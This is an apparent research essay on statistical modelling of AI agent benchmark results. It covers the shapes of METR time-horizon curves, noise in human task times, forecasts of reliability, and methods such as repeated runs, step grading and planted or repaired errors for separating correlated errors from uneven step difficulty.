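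Below that limit, the suite is still useful. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 is a little over an hour, a length for which METR has many more tasks. But a handful of tasks can change the 50% horizon of a strong model. When METR left out its public tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model had scored high. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

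Errors in the human times add to the uncertainty. METR calculates that 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of a task's true length. The longest listed times are probably too high on average, since overestimating a task's length moves it up the list. Correcting for this noise would lower the standard logistic's estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by about 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raise its estimate of the 80% horizon by about 9%. A logistic with one slope for all models would lower its 50% estimate by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes, so the correction would bring the two models' estimates closer together.

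Another correction raises horizons instead of lowering them. METR ignores human attempts that failed, although a failed ten-hour attempt suggests that the task takes more than ten hours. ErnestScribbler found that including them raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Nobody has yet published an estimate that makes both corrections.

The work-week horizons that Faisal reports depend on the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026. Newsroom America describes the lengths of these tasks as estimates. If those estimates are as noisy as METR's earlier ones, the curve will remain least certain for the longest tasks.

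### Modelling difficulty separately from length

The choice between a Weibull and a logistic curve matters less if analysts don't use human time as the measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian give each task its own difficulty, θ, which is a smooth, rising function of the logarithm of human time, plus one random term for the task's family and another for the task. A model with ability α succeeds with probability σ(α − βθ), where β is the same for every model. Averaging this probability over the difficulties of tasks of a given length gives the success rate at that length, so analysts don't have to choose the curve's shape in advance.

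This method predicted results on new task families better than the single-slope logistic on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, a range where difficulty hardly rises with task length. For the strongest models, the new and old curves are nearly the same within the range of the data.

A model's time horizon could stop tracking its ability on tasks longer than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily with the logarithm of task length beyond that point. If difficulty hardly rose between one week and one month, a small improvement in ability would extend a model's horizon from a week to a month. If difficulty rose more steeply than before, the horizon would seem to stall even though models were improving as fast as ever. A logistic or Weibull curve fitted to shorter tasks can't show whether either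 would happen.

Separating difficulty from length also gives the 80% horizon two possible meanings. Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time at each of eight one-hour tasks and never at two others. It is 95% reliable on a typical one-hour task, but its average over all ten is 76%. An hour is therefore within its 80% horizon only if the horizon is defined by the typical task rather than the average. Zhao describes a model by Jonas Moss in which the choice of definition changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. Someone giving an agent a new task of unknown difficulty needs the average, which METR tries to estimate with its pooled fit.

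### Which forecasts depend on the curve

The choice of curve has little effect on forecasts of the 50% horizon, but it matters more as the required reliability rises. The table shows how long it would take to reach a given success rate on four-week tasks, starting from a 50% horizon of 40 hours, if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months and the curve keeps its shape.

| Success rate on four-week tasks | Exponential | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Logistic, β = 1 |
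|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| 80% | 13 months | 17 months | 14 months |
| 99% | 29 months | 44 months | 31 months |

Horizons grow so quickly that even a 17-fold difference between 99% horizons amounts to only 15 months of growth. If growth slowed to one doubling every seven months, the same increase would take more than two years.

The value of splitting a task also depends on the curve. If a task four times as long as an agent's 50% horizon is split into four equal parts, the agent succeeds at each part half the time. If every part must succeed and nobody checks the work in between, it finishes the whole task 6% of the time. With an exponential curve, its success rate on the undivided task is also 6%. With either of the flatter curves in the first table, that rate is 20%, so splitting appears to lower the chance of success.

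If someone checks each part and the agent retries any that fail, splitting the task saves work with all three curves. When attempts are independent, each part takes two attempts on average, so the total work equals two attempts at the whole task. Retrying the whole task until it succeeds would take an average of 16 attempts with the exponential curve and five with the flatter curves. Splitting therefore cuts the work by a factor of eight with the exponential curve and 2.5 with the flatter ones.

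However, these figures are based on treating each part as an average task of its length, but the parts of a real task share its difficulty. If the hazard rate is constant within every task and only varies between tasks, splitting a task without checking the parts doesn't change its chance of success, however flat the pooled curve is. If some tasks are impossible for the agent, retrying them whole never works. A developer who wants to know whether splitting will help has to run the same tasks both whole and split.

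Comparisons with people are even more sensitive. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that forecasters should compare agents with people at each task length, instead of requiring a fixed success rate that people don't reach on long tasks. By this standard, it forecasts that agents will match people in roughly 2026 or 2027. METR has given its human success rates little weight because the participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks.

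Under the Weibull estimates, the task length at which people start to outperform agents depends heavily on the agent's horizon. If people have a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours and a shape of 0.37, and agents have a shape of 0.6, an agent with a five-hour horizon would do better than people on tasks of up to about 35 hours. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would do better on tasks of up to about 340 hours. This crossing point grows as the agent's horizon to the power 2.6, so a twofold error in the horizon produces about a sixfold error in the crossing point. Both crossing points are longer than any task in the suite that produced the estimates.

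For tasks that take months, defining success becomes a bigger problem than the formula. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require them to work with others. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI can complete a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or with none, and METR has no tasks that distinguish these cases. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. In its November update, models also did worse on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. A curve fitted to automatically graded software tasks can't show how success at such work will change with length.

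## Can success data tell correlated errors from uneven step difficulty?

Researchers cannot distinguish correlated errors from uneven step difficulty using success rates alone, because either can produce exactly the same curve of success rate against task length. Running the same task several times helps somewhat, but to find the cause, researchers have to grade individual steps or change something during a run.

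### One curve, three explanations

In Hilton's hardest-step model, from *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, the task gets n random numbers, the AI model gets m, and the side with the largest number wins. Only the order of the numbers matters, so we can assume they are all uniform between 0 and 1.

Take the task's side first. Its largest number, D, is the difficulty of its hardest step, and the run fails if all m of the AI model's numbers are below D, which has probability Dᵐ. Since D follows the distribution Beta(n,1), the average of Dᵐ is n/(n + m), and the success rate is

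1 − n/(n + m) = m/(m + n)

The AI model's largest number, p, follows Beta(m,1), and given p, each step succeeds independently with probability p. Averaging pⁿ over runs gives m/(m + n) again, just as Beta(19,1) gave 19/(19 + n).

This second calculation also describes correlated errors, where an agent finds all steps equally hard but is more reliable in some runs than in others. Both calculations give the same success rate at every task length, so even unlimited data on success rates could not favour one explanation over the other.

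The second version can also be put in terms of hazard rates. If p follows Beta(m,1), then −ln p follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/m. Each run therefore has a constant hazard rate, as Ord first proposed, but the rate differs between runs. The demographer James Vaupel and colleagues introduced the term frailty in 1979 for hidden differences of this kind in people's risk of death. If frailty follows a gamma distribution with mean λ and shape k, the success rate is

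S(t) = (1 + λt/k)^(−k)

With k = 1, this is Hilton's curve. As k grows, runs become more alike and the curve approaches Ord's exponential.

A third explanation is that each success makes the next step safer, perhaps because the agent is learning how a code base works. Imagine an urn with 19 white balls and one black ball. The agent draws a ball at each step, and a white ball means success. It then returns the ball and adds another white one. The chance of n successes in a row is

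19/20 × 20/21 × … × (18 + n)/(19 + n) = 19/(19 + n)

which is Hilton's formula with m = 19. In this version, no step is harder than another at the start and all runs begin alike.

### Accident-prone workers

Statisticians faced this problem a century ago. In *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, Greenwood and Yule (1920) asked why a few factory workers had several accidents while most had none. An accident might change a worker's later risk, or some workers might have a higher risk from the start. Greenwood and Yule expected both to be true.

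They assumed that each worker had a constant accident rate and that the rates followed a gamma distribution. The share of workers without an accident over a period t is then (c/(c + t))ʳ, where c and r are the distribution's parameters. When r = 1, this is Hilton's formula, with accident-free workers in place of successful runs. The table shows their results for 414 machinists over three months.

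| Accidents | Observed workers | Expected if all have the same rate | Expected if rates vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 296 | 256 | 299 |
| 1 | 74 | 122 | 69 |
| 2 | 26 | 30 | 26 |
| 3 or more | 18 | 6 | 20 |

Rates that differ between workers fit much better than equal ones, but contagion would fit just as well. If all the machinists began with a rate of 0.33 accidents per three months, and each accident raised a worker's rate by 0.74, the expected numbers would be identical to those in the last column. Greenwood and Yule found that a formula in which accidents raise later risk fitted the records well in a shop that made explosive shells, but they did not take the good fit as support for the theory behind it.

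In *On a General Class of "Contagious" Distributions*, Feller (1943) put the distributions of Greenwood and Yule in the same family as others by George Pólya and Jerzy Neyman. Statisticians now call it true contagion when one event makes another more likely, and apparent contagion when individuals simply differ in how likely they are to have events.

Each worker's history can help separate the two explanations. In the machinists example, true contagion would make accidents about twice as frequent at the end of the three months as at the beginning. If every worker had a constant rate, the frequency would not rise. Bates and Neyman, in *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness*, describe constant personal rates as the customary assumption of their field. The economist James Heckman, who reviewed earlier failed attempts that used only counts, says their work also showed that distinguishing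 the explanations requires individual histories.

But even complete histories may not be enough. *Polya-Lundberg Process*, a reference article, gives two equivalent definitions of a process. In one, events occur at a constant rate for each individual, but the rate varies between individuals. In the other, the process is a limit of urn models in which drawing a colour makes that colour more likely to be drawn again.

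The same thing can happen with AI runs. Suppose the agent's urn gains a white ball after each success and a black ball after each error. Every sequence of successes and errors then has the same probability as in a model where p varies between runs as Beta(19,1). A researcher with perfect records of millions of runs couldn't tell which model was correct without further assumptions or an experiment.

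### Heckman's urns

Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, studied the same question in employment. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed later. Heckman calls this true state dependence if unemployment itself raises the risk, and spurious state dependence if lasting personal differences explain the pattern. He illustrated the possibilities with four kinds of urn, where drawing a red ball means that the event occurs. Each kind of urn has a counterpart in AI runs if the event is an error.

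| Each person's urn | Counterpart in AI runs |
|---|---|
| All urns are identical and never change | Independent, equally likely errors |
| Urns differ but never change | Some runs are worse throughout, for example after a misread goal |
| Urns start identical, and drawing a red ball adds more red balls | Contagion |
| Urns start identical, and random balls replace some of the contents after every draw, whatever its colour | Runs pass through easier and harder stretches |

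Heckman's simplest test is a regression that predicts each outcome from the same person's earlier outcomes and gives every person a separate intercept. Without the intercepts, lasting differences between people would make earlier outcomes seem more influential than they are. In data on married women's employment, Heckman found that earlier work affected later work among women past their childbearing years. Methods that controlled poorly for differences between the women greatly overstated the effect.

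Personal differences in these data also faded with time, as in the last urn. The choice to model such differences as lasting or fading can change the conclusion. *Classification error in dynamic discrete choice models* reports that an earlier study, Hyslop (1999), found lasting differences much less important once its model allowed for influences that fade. The paper also concerns employment, but an analyst of agent logs faces the same choice.

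Varying the conditions is another way to separate explanations. *Econometric Mixture Models and More General Models for Unobservables in Duration Analysis* (Heckman and Taber, 1994) shows that variation in explanatory variables can help identify models of how long something lasts. For example, suppose two agents both succeed at 79% of five-step tasks and 16% of 100-step tasks. One has better and worse runs, and the other becomes safer as every run goes on. Giving both agents a better tool that halves their risk at every step could help tell them apart.

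| | Without the tool | With the tool, if runs differ | With the tool, if every run becomes safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 79% | 88% | 89% |
| 100 steps | 16% | 28% | 40% |

If some runs are riskier than others, the tool helps less in long tasks, because more of the high-risk runs survive the early steps and fail later. Success rates on short tasks show how much the tool lowers the risk, and those on long tasks then distinguish correlated errors from uneven step difficulty. This works only if the tool lowers the risk by the same factor in every run and at every step.

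### What repeated runs add

Repeating a task shows how much of the outcome persists from one run to the next. In Hilton's model, suppose the AI model's largest number stays the same in two runs, but the task's numbers are new each time. This might happen if the same faulty setup affects both runs while the agent takes a different route through the task. The chance that both runs succeed is

E[p²ⁿ] = m/(m + 2n)

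If the task's numbers stay the same and the AI model's are new, the chance is

E[(1 − Dᵐ)²] = 1 − 2n/(m + n) + n/(2m + n)

The table gives the chance that both runs succeed for three task lengths.

| Task length | Success in one run | All numbers new | Only the AI model's fixed | Only the task's fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = m/3 | 75% | 56% | 60% | 64% | 75% |
| n = m | 50% | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
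| n = 3m | 25% | 6% | 14% | 10% | 25% |

When n = m, repeated runs show whether anything persists from run to run, but not whether it comes from the task or the AI model. At other lengths the two cases differ slightly, by an amount that depends on Hilton's exact assumptions. A safer approach is to run several models on the same tasks and each model on several tasks.

The Toolathlon benchmark has such a design. Lee reports the results of three runs for each of 2,286 model-task pairs. The last column of the table shows the results we would expect if every run had the same chance of success.

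| Successes in three runs | Observed pairs | Expected if all runs have the same chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,485 | 1,018 |
| 1 | 267 | 945 |
| 2 | 248 | 293 |
| 3 | 286 | 30 |

Overall, 1,621 of the 6,858 runs succeeded, or 23.6%. Two runs of the same pair both succeeded 16.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% if all runs had the same chance. The intraclass correlation is therefore

(0.161 − 0.056) / (0.236 × 0.764) = 0.58

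This means that 58% of the variation in outcomes lies between pairs, which includes differences between tasks and differences between models. Lee reports a success rate of 38.6% for the best model. With rates between 0% and 38.6% and a mean of 23.6%, differences between the models' averages can account for at most about 0.20 of the 0.58. Most of the correlation must therefore come from the difficulty of the tasks or from particular models' trouble with particular tasks.

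Lee treats consistent failure as a sign that a model lacks the necessary ability, and mixed results as a sign of unreliability. Three runs are too few to distinguish the two for individual pairs, because even a pair with a 20% success rate fails all three runs about half the time.

The data also don't show how many of the 1,485 pairs that failed three times are impossible. The observed counts match a model in which 61% of all pairs are impossible, 9% always succeed and the rest succeed about half the time. Under that model, only about 6% of the pairs that failed three times would succeed at least once in 100 runs. A beta distribution of success rates comes within 30 pairs of every count, but it implies that 44% of those pairs would succeed at least once.

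More runs would settle that question, but they would not show what happens inside a run. An agent that succeeds half the time at a 20-step task might misread the brief in half its runs and make no other mistakes. It might instead have a 96.6% chance of success at each step, with independent errors. Or it might find every step easy except step 15, where it succeeds half the time. In all three cases, the pass/fail results of repeated runs look like tosses of a fair coin.

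### Designs that look inside a run

Researchers can distinguish these cases by observing or changing individual steps. The table compares the main designs.

| Design | What it can separate | What it leaves mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Grading every step | Hard steps from errors that cluster in certain runs | Shared causes and contagion |
| Item-response models | Model ability, step difficulty and differences between runs | Shared causes and contagion |
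| Planting errors | Contagion from differences between runs | The effects of planted and natural errors, if these differ |
| Repairing errors | Contagion from differences between runs | An error and its cause, if the repair removes both |
| Restarting from mid-run | Causes that act early from those that act late | A hard early step and an early shared cause |
| Using different models for different steps | Causes within one model from those in the input | Hard inputs and flaws that all the models share |

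### Grading every step

Suppose the agent continues after an error and a grader scores every step. Over many runs, a misread brief produces errors throughout half of the runs, a hard step produces errors mainly at step 15, and independent errors are scattered. To measure clustering, an analyst calculates each step's error rate and checks whether errors at different steps fall in the same runs more often than those rates predict.

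The runs should all be of the same task, because mixing easy and hard tasks also makes errors cluster, as in the household simulation that Lin and colleagues studied. Wan and colleagues' API chains succeeded more often than the product rule predicts, and grading every subtask in full-length chains would help to show whether this was because errors clustered or because agents skipped work.

A handful of runs per task can easily miss a correlation between steps that rarely fail. Li shows that if two steps fail together with probability q, it takes about 3/q runs to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. Two independent steps that each fail 5% of the time fail together in one run in 400, so about 1,200 runs are needed. In Li's own data, the number needed ranged from 102 to 2,966.

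Heckman's separate intercepts account for lasting differences between runs, but they bias estimates in short runs. If a 20-step run contains exactly one error, that error can't have another after it. Comparing each step with its own run's average therefore makes an error seem to lower the chance of another. Even when errors are independent, the estimated effect of one error on the next is about −0.05 in runs of 20 steps. Lee's estimate of drift also uses an intercept for each run, so lasting differences between runs can't explain it, but temporary ones, like those in Heckman's last urn, could.

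### Item-response models

Item-response models come from educational testing, where they estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of questions at the same time. A version for AI runs could estimate the probability p that a model gets a step right with

ln(p/(1 − p)) = θ − b + u + v

where θ is the model's ability and b is the step's difficulty. The term u covers a model's lasting trouble with a task, and v covers whatever makes a single run better or worse. A wide spread in b would indicate uneven steps, and a wide spread in v would indicate correlated errors.

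Estimating b requires several models' results on the same steps, and separating u from v requires repeated runs. The statistical model can't separate v from chance errors if the grader records only one final result per run. It also can't distinguish errors in a bad run that share a cause from errors that follow from an earlier one, unless the analyst adds a term for earlier errors.

*HIP-LLM* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method to estimate the chance that a language model will complete a number of future tasks without failure. It groups tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as Python. Results in one subdomain inform the estimates for others in the same domain. The paper uses a range of priors and reports a range of results. Its groups are kinds of task, so applying the method to steps would require further levels for tasks and runs.

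They also discuss a simpler method, by Evan Miller at Anthropic, that adjusts margins of error when related results come in clusters. Toolathlon's intraclass correlation is 0.58, so its 6,858 runs give an estimate of the average success rate only about as precise as 3,200 independent runs would. The true equivalent is even lower because different model-task pairs share models and tasks. The adjustment makes the margins of error more accurate but doesn't show why the results are related.

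### Planting and repairing errors

Experiments can distinguish between explanations that even perfect records can't tell apart. The table compares the chance of an error at step 2 for the earlier agent, whose urn gains a white ball after a success and a black one after an error, and for an agent whose p varies between runs as Beta(19,1).

| What happens at step 1 | Errors cause errors (urn) | Some runs are worse throughout |
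|---|---|---|
| Any result | 5% | 5% |
| The agent makes an error | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| A researcher plants an error in a random run | 9.5% | 5% |
| The agent makes an error and a researcher undoes it | 5% | 9.5% |

Planting an error in a run raises the risk of later errors only if errors cause further errors. If runs instead differ in how error-prone they are, the risk stays high after a natural error is repaired, because the error is still evidence that the run is probably a bad one. If both mechanisms are at work, the repair removes only the part of the extra risk that the error itself caused.

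Planted errors, such as those Sinha and colleagues used, may differ from those agents make, so researchers would learn more about ordinary runs by repairing natural errors. But they have to decide how much to repair. If an agent edits the wrong file because it has misunderstood the project, researchers could restore the file and leave the misunderstanding in the agent's notes. If they corrected the notes too, they would remove a shared cause along with the error, which would make contagion seem more important than it is.

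A hard step alone would not show up in either experiment. If an agent has a 50% chance of failing at step 15, planting or repairing an error at step 1 will not change that chance.

### Restarting from the middle of a run

Researchers can also use the restarts with which Shen and colleagues located failures to find when outcomes are settled, if they restart a random sample of all runs, including successful ones. A researcher saves each run at the halfway point and continues it twice. If V is the chance of success from the saved state, both continuations succeed with probability E[V²]. For the 20-step task with a 50% success rate, the three possible causes give different results.

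| Cause of failure | Both continuations from step 10 succeed |
|---|---|
| Misreading the brief in half of all runs | 50% |
| Independent errors with equal risk at every step | 35% |
| A coin toss at step 15 | 25% |

The result is 50% if the first ten steps decide the outcome and 25% if they have no influence on it. But a first step that succeeds half the time would also give 50%, so this method can't distinguish a hard early step from an early misreading that harms every later step. Grading the later steps would help, because only the misreading makes them fail too.

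Lee's proposed steering experiment would also copy runs when they are three-quarters complete. The steered copy would either return to a standard sequence of tool calls or receive a prompt that favours the usual tools. Returning to a standard sequence might also undo unrelated mistakes, so the prompt would be the cleaner test.

Without such an experiment, the benefits of restarting are easy to overestimate. Lee calculates that restarting the third of runs furthest from the usual path would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This estimate applies to pairs with mixed results and assumes that restarted runs would stay as close to the path as successful ones. But a full restart is another attempt by the same model at the same task, and such attempts succeeded 49.4% of the time in these pairs. If the restarted runs were spread evenly across the pairs, the gain would be about 4.5 percentage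 points, half of Lee's estimate.

### Using different models for different steps

Li tested whether two steps fail together because the same model does both or because some inputs are hard for any model. Six open models first classified network traffic and then identified the type of attack. A step counted as a failure if the correct label was not among the model's plausible labels, as determined by a preset threshold.

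Li compared the usual arrangement with two others. In one, a different model did the second step. In the other, Li shuffled the second step's results among samples, which leaves the error rates unchanged but removes any link between the steps that comes from the input. The table gives the correlation between failures at the two steps.

| Arrangement | RT-IoT2022 dataset | CIC-IDS-2018 dataset |
|---|---|---|
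| Same model for both steps | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Different models | 0.509 | 0.028 |
| Same model, shuffled samples | 0.006 | −0.004 |

In the first dataset, changing the model hardly affected the correlation between failures, while shuffling removed it. Li concludes that the failures coincided because some samples were hard at both steps. In the second dataset, failures were barely correlated.

The reasoning relies on a standard formula for covariance, the quantity from which correlations are calculated. Let μ₁(D) and μ₂(D) be the average failure rates of the two steps on a sample of difficulty D, and let c(D) be any extra tendency of a single model to fail at both. Then

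covariance with different models = Cov(μ₁(D), μ₂(D))

covariance with the same model = Cov(μ₁(D), μ₂(D)) + E[c(D)]

Subtracting the first from the second leaves the covariance due to using the same model. For the first dataset, Li estimated this at 0.0002, out of a total covariance of 0.018. The 95% interval runs from −0.0057 to 0.0053, so using the same model could account for up to about 30% of the total.

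"Hard samples" may also include flaws that all six models share. Li fine-tuned every model for the same tasks on the same labels, so a gap in the training data could make them all fail on the same samples. The experiment also couldn't detect contagion, because Li scored the second step on the correct category even when the first step had failed. In a real agent run, a second model that took over halfway would inherit the first one's mistakes, so researchers applying Li's test to such runs would have to start both models from the same correct state.

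### When the labels create the correlation

Li's first version of the experiment produced a much higher average correlation, 0.78. In that version, the second step asked for a standard name for the attack technique, and each traffic category had exactly one such name, so the second question repeated the first in different words. With a separate second task, the average fell to 0.30. The flawed version had also led Li to conclude that using the same model for both steps increased the correlation.

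A weaker overlap between two questions can have a similar effect. Suppose a model that gets the general category wrong always gets the specific type wrong too. If the failure rates are p₁ for the category and p₂ for the type, the correlation must be

√(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

With failure rates of 5% and 10%, this is 0.69, even if the model has no tendency to make related mistakes.

Agent benchmarks can have the same problem when passing one checkpoint requires passing another. If a grader checks whether an agent submitted a report and then whether the report is correct, every missing report counts as two failures. An analyst can avoid this by counting the second check only in runs that passed the first.
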